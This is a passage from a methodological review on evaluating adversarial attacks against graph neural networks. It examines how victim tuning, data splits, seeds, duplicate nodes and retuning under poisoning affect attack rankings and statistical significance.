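The reversal cannot be attributed to the honest clients' settings alone. The attackers' settings changed too, because Lachnit and Karame let each attacker search for a good response to the recommended configuration. The first column also compares attacks that each had their own original settings. The recommended configuration came from a search that considered backdoor accuracy as well as clean accuracy, so ordinary tuning would not necessarily select it. The study shows that a ranking can depend heavily on training settings, but it doesn't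 isolate the effect of switching from fixed to tuned victims.

### An earlier lesson from adversarial training

Researchers had already met a version of this problem when comparing defences. Adversarial training is a defence in which the model learns from attacked images. The standard version creates these images by projected gradient descent (PGD), which here changes pixels instead of edges. TRADES, a 2019 method that balances clean accuracy against accuracy under attack, appeared to improve substantially on standard adversarial training.

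*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) traced TRADES's improvement over standard PGD training largely to when training stopped. With PGD training on CIFAR-10, the error rate on attacked test images fell to 43.2%, then climbed to 51.4% by the end. The published TRADES result, 43.4%, came from a model whose training had stopped early. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. Comparing a fully trained PGD model with an early-stopped TRADES model gives TRADES an 8-point advantage, which disappears when both are stopped early.

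They had chosen the best stopping point using test images, which leaks information from the test set. To check that this leak didn't cause the result, they held out 1,000 training images for validation and used them to decide when to stop training a smaller network. Its error was 46.9%, almost the same as the 46.7% at the stopping point chosen with the test images.

*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that early stopping on validation data became the default, but that it matters less with plenty of data. With 20 million generated images added to CIFAR-10, the best model appeared at the end of training. A setting that decides a comparison on a small dataset may therefore matter little on a large one.

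Methods also differed in settings other than stopping time. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) listed the settings behind 21 methods and found inconsistent learning rates, batch sizes and weight decay. They retrained PGD and TRADES models on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. With a weight decay of 0.0005 for PGD and 0.0002 for TRADES, as in earlier implementations, PGD training had slightly higher accuracy, 52.2% against 51.5%. When both used 0.0005 and one other training detail was also matched, TRADES had the higher accuracy, 53.8% against 51.9%.

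This reversal doesn't require an interaction between method and weight decay. The higher weight decay helped both methods by similar amounts, and the order changed because only one of them used it. Giving both methods the same settings fixes a comparison like that, but it doesn't resolve the reversal in the invented table at the start of this section. There, both attacks are already run against the same victim in each column, and the order still depends on the column.

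Judging a method by one fixed configuration can also be reasonable. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, argues that the same hyperparameters should work reasonably well across datasets and architectures, because a method that needs several runs to find good settings is no longer fast. It reports that two earlier methods, ZeroGrad and AAER, failed to produce a robust model even after a hyperparameter search. The argument is sound when the benchmark counts tuning time. It is weaker for a benchmark of attacks, because the victim model's owner does the tuning and it takes none of the attacker's time.

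Tuning on clean accuracy can itself leave the choice almost to chance. Pang and colleagues trained one large network with three values of weight decay:

| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% |
| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% |

Clean accuracy is 0.07 points higher with 0.0002 than with 0.0005, a difference of seven test images out of 10,000, yet accuracy under attack differs by 4.5 points. Tuning on another validation set could easily select 0.0005 instead. When a victim is tuned on a single split, several points of its robustness may therefore depend on which images happened to be in the validation set.

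## How much does the split matter, and how many are enough?

The changed ranking that Shchur and colleagues found on a new split concerned ordinary accuracy, not attacks. They compared GCN, GAT, MoNet and three versions of GraphSAGE on eight datasets, training every model from 20 sets of initial weights on each of 100 random splits. The table gives some of their accuracies on the usual split and the new one, with the max-pooling version of GraphSAGE:

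| | Cora, usual split | Cora, other split | PubMed, usual split | PubMed, other split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 81.9% | 79.0% | 79.0% | 69.5% |
| GAT | 82.8% | 77.9% | 77.0% | 69.5% |
| MoNet | 82.2% | 77.9% | 77.7% | 70.7% |
| GraphSAGE | 77.4% | 74.5% | 76.6% | 70.3% |

GCN rises from third to first on Cora and falls from first to joint last on PubMed. Over all 100 splits, though, GCN, GAT and MoNet averaged within half a point of each other on Cora, so the new split reordered models that were nearly tied. This version of GraphSAGE averaged about five points lower than those three and came last on both Cora splits.

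The choice of split mattered less in a study of defences. In *Variational Inference for Graph Convolutional Networks in the Absence of Graph Data*, Elinas, Bonilla and Tiao (2019) proposed a GCN that treats the given edges as uncertain and learns how far to trust each one. They poisoned Cora and CiteSeer by removing up to 2,000 edges or adding up to 5,000, with ten altered graphs at each level. Their main experiments used fixed splits, and an appendix repeats them on random splits shared by all the models. Accuracy fell a little for every model, and the new model still did best overall, especially when many false edges had been added. A rival that averages over several possible graphs did slightly better when 1,000 or 2,000 edges were missing.

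Elinas and colleagues' main conclusion therefore held where the lead was large. But they compared defences against one kind of attack, so we can't tell from their result whether two attacks would swap ranks on another split.

For attacks, the most direct evidence is the spread in Ngo and colleagues' results. When each attack could change one edge at test time, the standard deviation of its misclassification rate on a GCN was 3 to 7 points on the three citation graphs. The deviations were often much larger on Chameleon and Squirrel, two graphs of Wikipedia pages. The simple baseline, L¹D-RND, averaged a 24.93% misclassification rate on Squirrel, with a standard deviation of 33.09 points. A rate can't fall below zero, so the baseline must have had a high rate in a few runs and a rate near zero in many others. These deviations combine variation between splits with variation between runs on the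 same split, so they don't show how much came from the splits.

### What a new split changes

Ngo and colleagues use 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. On Cora, that is about 270 papers for training, 270 for validation and 2,170 for testing. A new split changes an attack's score in at least three ways.

The split changes which of a target's neighbours have labels during training. If paper P cites a labelled paper on neural networks, P's words help predict that paper's topic, so training adjusts the weights to make those words count towards "neural networks". This tends to give P a larger margin and make it harder to attack. When 10% of papers are labelled, a paper with four neighbours has no labelled neighbour on about 66% of random splits ($0.9^4$), so the same paper may have this protection on only some splits. In a poisoning attack, a false edge to a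 labelled paper also changes what the network learns.

A different split can also change the winning configuration, which affects margins and depth as described above. The targets change too, because a paper can be a target only if it is in the test set and the victim classifies it correctly. Ngo and colleagues choose some targets by margin, so the list can differ even between two runs on one split.

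With only 50 targets per run, the choice of targets matters a good deal. If each target independently had a 30% chance of misclassification, the misclassification rate would have a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points across runs. The standard deviations on Cora are smaller, about 4 or 5 points, probably because the targets come from groups with very different success rates. Much of the variation between runs could therefore be sampling noise. Similarly, Bouthillier and colleagues found that in three classification tasks, the limited size of the test set explained most of the variation in ordinary accuracy from resampling the data.

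### Tuning on 270 nodes

The choice of configuration is noisy as well. If a configuration's true accuracy is 82%, its measured accuracy on 270 validation nodes has a standard error, or typical chance error, of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.82\times 0.18}{270}}\approx 0.023,$$

which is 2.3 percentage points. Ngo and colleagues tried 2,187 configurations of the GCN on each split. Accuracy on 270 nodes can take only 271 values, so at least nine configurations must share a score. In practice the ties are probably much larger, because most sensible configurations score within a few points of each other.

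Testing all configurations on the same nodes makes comparisons somewhat less noisy, because the difference in accuracy between two configurations depends only on the nodes that exactly one of them gets right. With 20 such nodes, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{20}/270$, or 1.7 points. A configuration that is truly one point better than another would still score lower about 27% of the time, and here it is compared with 2,186 others.

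Cawley and Talbot showed that continuing a search despite this noise can make the chosen model worse. They drew 1,000 datasets of 64 points each from a known distribution and tuned a classifier on each by cross-validation. The cross-validation error kept falling throughout the search, but the true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, because the search had started to fit chance features of the sample. They concluded that low noise in a selection score matters at least as much as lack of bias. In their experiments, the effect of this over-fitting was often as large as the difference between two learning algorithms.

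On graphs, the size of the validation set can affect a model's test accuracy. In *Rethinking the Setting of Semi-supervised Learning on Graphs*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2022) tuned five graph networks on Cora with validation sets of different sizes, keeping the training set at 140 nodes. Increasing the validation set from 100 to 500 nodes raised test accuracy by up to 1 to 3 points, although the validation labels could affect a model only through its hyperparameters.

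They then took the idea to an extreme with a method called ValidUtil, which they describe as a kind of "reduction to absurdity". It treats the label of each validation node as one more hyperparameter:

1. Train a network as usual and let it guess the labels of the validation nodes.
2. Take one validation node, try every possible label for it as extra training data, and keep the label that gives the highest validation accuracy. This is usually the true label.
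3. Repeat for the other validation nodes, then train a final network on the training labels and all the chosen labels.

The method is within the usual rules of tuning, but the final network has in effect trained on the validation labels. The method raised a plain GCN's accuracy on Cora from about 81.5% to 85.8%, slightly above the 85.5% of the best published method in the comparison.

This matters less when comparing attacks than when comparing defences, because every attack faces the same victim model, whose owner may use any available labels. But defences with more hyperparameters can be tuned more closely to the validation labels. Ngo and colleagues tried 4,374 configurations of the defence GRAND on each split, but only six of GCN-Jaccard, another defence.

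For attacks, the main problem is that nearly tied configurations can differ in robustness, as Pang and colleagues showed with their weight-decay results for images. Retuning on each split averages over this noise but doesn't remove it.

### Is PR-BCD stronger than Nettack on Cora?

A comparison by Ngo and colleagues shows how much five splits can establish. They attacked a tuned GCN on Cora at test time, changing one edge per target. The misclassification rate was 32.13% under PR-BCD and 29.60% under Nettack. Each figure covers 750 attacks, from five splits with three runs per split and 50 targets per run. PR-BCD therefore succeeded 241 times and Nettack 222 times, a difference of 19.

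The table gives standard deviations of 0.04 for PR-BCD and 0.05 for Nettack. These must be fractions, meaning 4 and 5 percentage points, although the rates beside them are percentages. With 50 targets, a run's rate can change only in steps of 2 points, so any nonzero standard deviation over 15 runs would be at least about half a point. The next row, for the defence GNNGuard, gives deviations in percentage points, such as 3.34. Reading 0.04 and 0.05 as percentage points would make PR-BCD's lead appear to be about 150 standard errors.

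With the right units, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{4^2+5^2}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of independent results for each attack. If all 15 runs are independent, this is 1.65 points, and the lead of 2.53 points is 1.5 standard errors. If runs on the same split always gave the same result, there would be only five independent results, and the lead would be 0.9 standard errors. Rounding in the published deviations could move these figures to anywhere between 1.4 and 1.7, or between 0.8 and 1.0. The usual threshold is about 2 standard errors, and somewhat more with so few results.

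The experiment doesn't establish which attack is stronger. Under poisoning, the order reverses and Nettack leads 33.47% to 32.80%, a difference of five targets out of 750. On PubMed, GOttack leads FGA at test time by two targets.

However, five splits are enough for some comparisons. The baseline misclassified 13.20% of the Cora targets, 18.9 percentage points less than PR-BCD. Even with five independent results per attack, that difference is about 7.5 standard errors.

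### Why more seeds can't replace more splits

The gap between 1.5 and 0.9 standard errors comes from two kinds of variation. Let $\sigma_S$ be the standard deviation between splits and $\sigma_\xi$ the standard deviation between seeds on the same split. With $K$ splits and $R$ seeds per split, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma_S^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma_\xi^2}{KR}.$$

Extra seeds shrink only the second term. For example, if both standard deviations are 3 points:

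| Splits | Seeds per split | Victims trained after tuning | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 1.55 points |
| 5 | 300 | 1,500 | 1.34 points |
| 15 | 1 | 15 | 1.10 points |

Fifteen splits with one seed each give a more precise estimate than five splits with 300 seeds each. They also take more compute, because every new split needs its own tuning. Tuning the GCN of Ngo and colleagues takes 2,187 training runs per split, while adding a seed to an existing split takes one.

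In Shchur and colleagues' results, the split matters more than the seed. The GCN's average accuracy on PubMed differed by 9.5 points between two splits, while the standard deviation across seeds was 0.5 points on the usual split and 1.0 on the other. Any number of seeds on the usual split would have given about 79%, without showing that another split could give less than 70%.

Bouthillier and colleagues measured the same thing on five tasks in image recognition, language and biology. They varied one source of randomness at a time, with 200 runs for each. Resampling the data caused the most variance, and changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much. Repeating the hyperparameter search with different random choices caused about as much as changing the initial weights.

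They also measured how well different kinds of repetition estimate a model's average performance. Ideally, every run uses a new split and is tuned again. At best, 100 runs that varied only the initial weights were about as informative as two ideal runs, because all 100 shared a split and a configuration and so tended to err in the same direction. When the runs varied everything except the tuning, 100 of them were as informative as between two and 100 ideal runs, depending on the task. They took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 for 100 ideal runs. This shortcut is riskier for an attack benchmark, since a single configuration may favour one attack on every split.

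Seeds still matter, occasionally a great deal. Shchur and colleagues found that GAT's accuracy on a graph of Amazon photography products fell below 40% in 138 of 2,000 runs, although its median accuracy was close to that of the other graph networks. Li, Ding and colleagues ranked seven networks with ten different seeds and counted how often a pair's order differed from its order under the first seed. Out of 189 possible changes on each dataset, they counted 45 on CiteSeer, 67 on Cora and 107 on PubMed. Random rankings would give about 95.

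On four new datasets they built, the counts were 0, 0, 5 and 9. Each dataset consists of 100 graphs sampled from one larger graph, and a network's score is its average over all 100. Much of the improvement probably comes from that averaging. This approach is also closer to testing on new graphs than repeated splits of Cora are, although the sampled graphs partly overlap.

### Comparing attacks on the same splits

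The calculation for PR-BCD and Nettack treated their results as unrelated. In fact Ngo and colleagues ran both on the same five splits, and a split that makes the victim fragile should help both attacks. Subtracting one result from the other on each split removes this shared variation. In an invented example:

| Split | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 28% | 36% | 31% | 35% | 30% | 32.0% |
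| Attack B | 26% | 33% | 29% | 31% | 29% | 29.6% |
| Difference | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2.4 |

If the results are treated as two unrelated sets of five, the lead of 2.4 points is only 1.3 standard errors. But the differences on each split have a standard deviation of only 1.14 points, so the standard error of their average is 0.51 points and the lead is 4.7 standard errors. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend pairing results this way, with shared seeds as well as shared splits where possible.

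How much pairing would help PR-BCD depends on the correlation $r$ between the two attacks' results across splits. With deviations of 4 and 5 points, the standard deviation of the difference is

$$\sqrt{4^2+5^2-2r\times 4\times 5}.$$

If $r$ is 0.8, this comes to 3 points, and with five splits the lead is 1.9 standard errors, still less than the 2.8 that a conventional test requires with five differences. The published tables give a separate deviation for each attack, so readers can't recover $r$ from them. With a table of differences, or the result for each split, readers could do the calculation properly.

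### Random splits overlap

Random splits of one graph reuse the same nodes. With 10% of nodes for training and 80% for testing, two training sets share about 10% of their nodes, and two test sets share about 80%. Whether this overlap is a problem depends on the claim being made.

Splits drawn separately at random give independent estimates of $\mu(a)$, even if they share nodes, so the formulas above apply. But $\mu(a)$ describes only one graph, so claims about new data from the same source are harder to support.

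Nadeau and Bengio proposed a well-known correction for the wider claim in 2000. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences across $K$ splits, the corrected standard error is

$$s\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}+\frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}}.$$

With ten splits of 90% training and 10% test data, the correction increases the standard error by about 45%. With five splits and the 10/10/80 division, there are eight test nodes for each training node, and the standard error becomes 6.4 times as large. After this correction, even PR-BCD's 19-point lead over the baseline would be only about 1.2 standard errors if the two attacks' results were uncorrelated.

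The correction doesn't suit this setting. It assumes that results depend on the number of training examples but hardly on which ones are chosen, which is doubtful with 270 labelled papers. The formula also uses the size of the whole test set, although each run attacks only 50 nodes. With $n_{\text{test}} = 50$, the correction multiplies the standard error by 1.4 instead of 6.4. Neither figure is very reliable, and testing on more graphs is a better way to support a broader claim.

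### How many splits are enough?

The answer depends on the size of the lead and on how much the paired differences vary. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of $\delta$ points with a conventional 5% test, a benchmark needs roughly

$$K\approx 7.8\left(\frac{s}{\delta}\right)^2+2$$

splits, where $s$ is again the standard deviation of the differences. For some plausible values:

| Standard deviation of the difference | Lead of 5 points | Lead of 2.5 points | Lead of 1 point |
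|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4 | 8 | 34 |
| 4 points | 8 | 23 | 128 |
| 6 points | 14 | 48 | 285 |

If PR-BCD's and Nettack's results on Cora were uncorrelated, $s$ would be about 6.4 points, and comparing the two attacks reliably would take around 50 splits. With $s$ at 4 points, five splits are enough to reliably detect only leads of about 6.5 points or more. Detecting a lead of 0.3 points, like some of those that SGA's developers reported over Nettack, would take about 1,400 splits. Attacking more targets in each run reduces $s$ and takes less compute than running more splits, because it requires no further tuning.

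Bouthillier and colleagues suggest comparing two methods by how often one beats the other in paired runs, instead of by its average lead. They propose a 75% win rate as the level that counts as a meaningful improvement, and they also require a confidence interval for the win rate to lie above 50%. They calculate that 29 paired runs keep the rates of false alarms and missed improvements at about 5% each. In their simulations, comparing a single run of each method missed about 75% of the meaningful improvements and gave a false alarm about 10% of the time.

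Five splits are too few for any test that only counts how many splits each attack wins. If two attacks were equally strong, one of them would still win all five splits 6.25% of the time, which is above the usual 5% limit. With six splits, that chance falls to about 3%.

### Many attacks on a few graphs

A benchmark with seven attacks has 21 possible pairs. If all the attacks were equally strong and each pair had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, there would be a 66% chance of at least one false alarm. The pairs aren't independent, so the exact figure differs, but making many comparisons still raises the risk. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. To count as significantly stronger, one attack must then lead another by about 3 standard errors with many splits, or nearly 7 with only five. Researchers who choose one or two comparisons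 before running the experiment need a much smaller correction.

The highest score in a table of attacks, like the winning configuration's score in tuning, is probably partly due to luck. Suppose seven attacks are equally strong, and each one's score has a standard deviation of 4 points across splits. Averaging over five splits would leave a standard error of about 1.8 points, and if the errors were independent, the highest of the seven scores would be expected to exceed their average by about 2.4 points. Testing all the attacks on the same splits makes their errors more alike, which reduces this effect.

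Average ranks need similar caution. In Ngo and colleagues' results, Nettack has an average rank of 1.65 for poisoning across 60 rankings, one for each combination of three citation graphs, four victims and five budgets. An average attack would get 4, so if the rankings are independent, Nettack is about 9 standard errors better than chance.

The rankings aren't independent, however. Nettack makes its changes one at a time, so its first change is the same with a budget of two as with a budget of one. The four victims also share graphs and splits. If only the three graphs count as independent, Nettack's rank is about 2 standard errors better than chance. That result is good evidence that Nettack does well on these graphs, but weak evidence about citation graphs in general. Bouthillier and colleagues likewise note that the usual rank tests have little power when a study has only three to five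 datasets. An alternative they mention, better suited to small collections, is to accept a method only if it wins on every dataset, with a correction for the number of comparisons.

Average ranks also don't show the size of each lead. GOttack's lead of two targets on PubMed moves it up one place, and a lead of 100 targets over the same rival would do the same. To avoid this, Shchur and colleagues also reported relative accuracy, setting the best model's accuracy on each split to 100% and expressing the others relative to it. MoNet and one version of GraphSAGE tied with an average rank of 2.7, but their relative accuracies were 99.0% and 98.3%.

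Ngo and colleagues say their benchmark isn't meant to rank attacks. Their strongest findings are large differences that hold across several graphs, and these don't depend on which attack comes first in a row where the results are close.

### Duplicate nodes in Chameleon and Squirrel

More splits can't correct a fault in the dataset. In the Chameleon and Squirrel datasets, the task is to predict which of five traffic levels a Wikipedia page has. *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily* (Platonov, Diskin and colleagues, 2023) found that both datasets contain large groups of nodes with exactly the same monthly traffic and neighbours. One group in Squirrel has 48 nodes that share 15 neighbours and an average traffic of 370,193 visits.

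| | Chameleon | Squirrel |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes in the original graph | 2,277 | 5,201 |
| Duplicates | 1,387 (61%) | 2,978 (57%) |
| Nodes left after filtering | 890 | 2,223 |
| GraphSAGE accuracy on duplicates | 74.9% | 51.7% |
| GraphSAGE accuracy on other nodes | 46.2% | 34.7% |

*Learning Pseudo-Riemannian Manifolds for Heterophilic Graphs via Graph Signature* (2026) calls these nodes "exact duplicates", which is slightly too strong, since Platonov and colleagues note that their features may differ. The shared neighbours and traffic are still enough to cause a leak, because a model can label a test node by finding a training node with the same neighbours.

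Random splitting recreates this leak every time. When 10% of nodes are used for training, a test node from the group of 48 has at least one duplicate in the training set on 99.3% of splits. Averaging over 100 splits would only give a more precise estimate of performance on a faulty graph.

The duplicates also affect some models more than others. Platonov and colleagues tested 17 models before and after removing the duplicates. FSGNN ranked first on both original graphs, but fourth on the filtered Chameleon and tenth on the filtered Squirrel. On Chameleon, GCN rose from tenth to third even though its accuracy fell from 50.2% to 40.9%.

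Ngo and colleagues list 2,277 nodes for Chameleon and 5,201 for Squirrel, so they attacked the unfiltered graphs. Their finding that FGA does best on heterophilic graphs while Nettack does badly is based only on these two datasets. Some of the differences are far too large to be noise. On Squirrel, with one edge change at test time, PR-BCD caused a misclassification rate of 69.87% and Nettack 1.87%. But duplicates could have affected the result in either direction. A target with many labelled duplicates may be hard to attack, because one false edge leaves most of its neighbourhood intact. But a victim model trained to recognise neighbourhoods may rely less on the words on a page and be easier to mislead with false edges. Repeating the attacks on the filtered graphs would show whether, and in which direction, duplicates affected the result.

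Researchers haven't fully switched to the filtered graphs. *Efficient Dynamic Algorithms for Graph Neural Networks with Non-Linear Propagation* (2026) still uses the original graphs for its main results, with splits it calls standard, and reports results on the filtered graphs in an appendix. *Learning Pseudo-Riemannian Manifolds for Heterophilic Graphs via Graph Signature* describes the filtered graphs as widely adopted.

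Filtering makes the graphs smaller, so tuning is noisier. A 10/10/80 split of the filtered Chameleon leaves only 89 validation nodes. At an accuracy of about 41%, a configuration's score has a standard error of 5.2 points, more than twice that for Cora.

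## Which victim should the attack face?

Tuning has so far meant choosing the configuration with the best accuracy on clean validation data. A developer might instead tune again after the data has changed, or tune for accuracy under attack. The attacker might also know the finished model and design an attack for it. Each case gives a benchmark a different victim, and each answers a different question:

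| Victim | How the developer chooses the configuration | Question the benchmark answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned on clean data | Best accuracy before any attack | How much harm does the attack do to a developer who doesn't expect it? |
| Retuned on poisoned data | Best accuracy on the data available after the attack | How much harm remains after routine tuning? |
| Tuned for robustness | Best accuracy under a simulated attack | How well can a developer prepare? |
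| Met by an adaptive attack | Any of the above, but the attacker knows the result | How bad can it get? |

### Tuned on clean data

Ngo and colleagues tune every victim on the clean graph, as a developer would if they wanted the most accurate model and weren't thinking about attackers. This suits evasion attacks, because the developer finishes tuning before the attacker changes anything.

Poisoning fits less neatly. For each target, the protocol works like this:

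1. Tune the victim on the clean graph and train it with the winning configuration.
2. Pick a target that this model classifies correctly, and let the attack change some edges.
3. Train a new victim on the changed graph, with the same configuration.
4. Check whether the new victim gets the target wrong.

If the graph was poisoned before training, the developer never had a clean version and couldn't have tuned hyperparameters on it. Step 3, however, combines weights trained on the poisoned graph with hyperparameters tuned on the clean one.

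For these attacks, the mismatch probably matters little. The attacker changes at most five of Cora's 5,069 edges to fool one target, so accuracy on the 270 or so validation nodes should barely change. Retuning would mostly reorder configurations that were nearly tied. It would also take a lot of compute, because each target has its own changed graph. Retuning a GCN for 50 targets would take 50 × 2,187 = 109,350 training runs for just one attack, budget, split and seed. All the tuning in the benchmark took only about three times as many.

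The argument fails when the attacker wants to lower accuracy everywhere. Such poison also changes validation accuracy, so the victim may select a different configuration.

### Retuned on poisoned data

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), in *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters*, studied a learner who retunes. The hyperparameter in question is the strength of $L_2$ regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Training minimises

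$$\mathcal{L}(D,w)+\frac{e^{\lambda}}{2}\|w\|^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary loss on data $D$ and $w$ holds the weights. A larger $\lambda$ means a heavier penalty, and $\lambda=-\infty$ means none.

Write $D_{\text{tr}}$ for the clean training data, $D_p$ for the attacker's poison and $D_{\text{val}}$ for the validation data. The attack is then

$$\min_{\lambda}\,\max_{D_p}\;\mathcal{L}(D_{\text{val}},w^\star)\quad\text{where}\quad w^\star\in\arg\min_{w}\left[\mathcal{L}(D_{\text{tr}}\cup D_p,w)+\frac{e^{\lambda}}{2}\|w\|^2\right].$$

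This is a bilevel problem, meaning that one optimisation problem contains another. The inner problem is ordinary training on poisoned data. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses poison to raise the validation loss and the learner chooses $\lambda$ to lower it. Earlier formulations included the attacker's maximisation but held $\lambda$ constant.

A model with a single weight is enough to show what retuning can repair. Suppose the learner wants to estimate an average whose true value is 1, and the training data has average $m$. Minimising $\frac{1}{2}(w-m)^2+\frac{1}{2}e^{\lambda}w^2$ gives

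$$w^\star=\frac{m}{1+e^{\lambda}}.$$

On clean data $m=1$, so the best choice is no regularisation. If poison raises $m$ to 1.5, a learner who keeps that setting estimates 1.5, while one who retunes on trusted data chooses $e^\lambda=0.5$ and recovers the true value. But if poison lowers $m$ to 0.5, retuning doesn't help, because regularisation can only lower the estimate further.

Both kinds of poison do the same harm to a learner with a constant $\lambda$. An attacker who expects retuning would choose the kind that lowers the average. So it isn't enough to plan an attack against a constant $\lambda$ and let the learner retune afterwards, because that attack may use the other kind.

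### What changed when the learner could retune

In *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023) ran larger experiments on three two-class image problems: handwritten 0 against 8, trousers against pullovers, and aeroplanes against frogs. The learner had 5,000 training images, and the attacker could replace up to 1,750 (35%) of them. The learner also had a trusted validation set of 500 images, or 1,000 for aeroplanes and frogs. Every result is an average over ten random splits.

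For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, they compared four ways of setting $\lambda$ and designed a separate attack against each:

| Choice of $\lambda$ | Test error without poison | Effect of adding poison |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | Low | Error rises sharply |
| Chosen by cross-validation on clean data, then kept | Low | Error rises sharply |
| Large constant | Higher, above all for aeroplanes and frogs | Error rises moderately |
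| Learned with the trusted validation set | Low | Error rises moderately |

Ngo and colleagues also keep the $\lambda$ value chosen on clean data in their poisoning tests. Here, doing so protected the learner little. Retuning $\lambda$ kept the error on clean data low and, with a lot of poison, performed about as well as the large constant. The learned $\lambda$ rose as the attacker added poison and then levelled off.

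The 2021 experiments, also on logistic regression, showed the same pattern on three similar problems, one of which used photographs of dogs and fish. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues concluded that constant hyperparameters give an "overly pessimistic" view of how robust a learner is. Their main example was a 2015 study by Xiao and colleagues, which found regularised linear classifiers very vulnerable to poisoning but kept $\lambda$ fixed regardless of how much poison the attacker added.

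In 2023 Carnerero-Cano and colleagues repeated the comparison on neural networks with two hidden layers, leaving out the value chosen by cross-validation because the search would have taken too long. Retuning helped more than it had for logistic regression. They suggest that a more flexible model gives the attacker more ways to move the boundary between the classes, so regularisation has more to prevent.

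Strong regularisation seems to give real protection against poisoning, and retuning selects it when there is a lot of poison. When $\lambda$ was fixed at a large constant, the error rose only moderately, even though the attacker's problem was easier than against the retuning learner. This is some reassurance that the retuning learner's robustness is not just the result of a weak attack, which is a concern because the attacker's gradient-based search may stop at a merely local solution.

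The order of moves also matters. In this invented example, the entries are validation errors:

| | Weak regularisation | Strong regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Poison X | 30% | 15% |
| Poison Y | 10% | 20% |

If the learner always uses weak regularisation, the attacker picks X and the error is 30%. If the learner can choose but must commit before the attacker does, it picks strong regularisation, the attacker picks Y, and the error is 20%. If the attacker must commit first and the learner then retunes, the attacker picks X and the error is 15%.

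The equation has the minimum on the outside, so it describes a learner who commits first. In a real poisoning, the data changes before the developer tunes, so even this formulation can be somewhat too pessimistic, though never more so than a constant $\lambda$. The experiments move both sides in small steps to look for a point where neither gains by moving, and at such a point the order makes no difference.

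### Does the developer have clean validation data?

The results of those experiments all depend on the trusted validation set. Cross-validation on the poisoned data cannot replace it, because every fold would contain poison. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that having a small clean set is often realistic, for instance when the developer can vouch for a few of the data sources.

A larger trusted validation set wasn't always better, because in this worst case the attacker can see it too and design poison that also works well on other data. When the learner retuned, smaller sets gave lower test error for digits and clothing, while larger ones gave lower test error for aeroplanes and frogs.

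For graphs, Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs*, rejected the assumption of a clean validation set. They studied attackers who change the labels of training nodes but not the graph itself. They tried every possible change to a single label on a 93-node fragment of a citation graph, which had only 19 training labels. The worst change lowered a GCN's accuracy from 81% to 64%, averaged over ten splits.

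They found six faults in how earlier studies had tested such attacks:

| Fault | Why it misleads | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Validation set much larger than training set, such as 500 nodes against 140 | A real developer would train on most of those labels, and tuning on a realistic number is noisier | Equal sizes |
| No standard deviation across splits | Results on sparsely labelled graphs vary a lot between splits | Mean and deviation over ten splits |
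| Undefended victims only | Some models are built to tolerate wrong labels | Include such models |
| Same number of labels from every class | Real classes differ in size | Draw the nodes at random |
| Default hyperparameters | The defaults suit clean labels | Tune after the attack |
| Clean validation labels | The attacker could reach those labels too | Poison the whole labelled set, then split it |

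Of the remedies, drawing nodes at random weakened the attacks most on average. The difference was as large as 17 points for attacks that choose labels by optimisation. Tuning had the next largest weakening effect, although the developer tried only 20 configurations. Poisoning the validation labels, however, made every attack stronger. With all the remedies in place, the LAFAK attack did about 9 points less damage on Cora-ML, a version of the Cora graph, averaged over several victims.

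Ngo and colleagues avoid most of these faults by using equal training and validation sets, random splits and defended victims. The last fault doesn't apply to their work, because their attacks change edges and leave every label correct.

### Attacks no better than random changes

Some published attacks lost their advantage over random label changes once the victim was tuned. The MG attack had been reported as the best, but against a tuned GCN on Cora-ML, it did no better than random changes when the attacker could alter 5% or 15% of the labels. Lingam and colleagues saw the same on other models and datasets.

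Their results on two larger graphs give exact figures. The table shows the victim's accuracy after the attack, so lower means a stronger attack:

| Labels changed | Random changes | Random changes to well-connected nodes | LP | MG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoraFull, 5% | 57.0% | 55.7% | 57.4% | 56.2% |
| CoraFull, 30% | 51.3% | 48.6% | 49.1% | 31.7% |
| Large citation graph, 1% | 67.1% | 66.6% | 66.2% | 67.2% |
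| Large citation graph, 5% | 66.9% | 66.1% | 55.6% | 66.7% |

With 5% of the labels changed on CoraFull, picking well-connected nodes and giving them random wrong labels beat both published attacks. On the large graph, MG was never more than 0.4 points better than random changes. But optimisation sometimes helps, since MG was by far the strongest of the four attacks on CoraFull at 30%, and LP was by far the strongest on the large graph at 5%. The large graph has only one split, so small differences there mean little.

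Lingam and colleagues also found a pair of attacks whose order depends on tuning. Both are versions of their own method. One may change a label to any class, and the other may only swap labels between two chosen classes. Against an untuned GCN on Cora-ML, the accuracies were:

| Labels changed | Any class | Two classes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| 10% | 67.0% | 70.4% |
| 15% | 59.1% | 65.5% |
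| 20% | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| 30% | 47.8% | 45.8% |

The less restricted attack is stronger at every level up to 20%, by as much as 6.4 points. Against a tuned victim, it is no longer stronger, and the two-class versions of the attacks did better on average.

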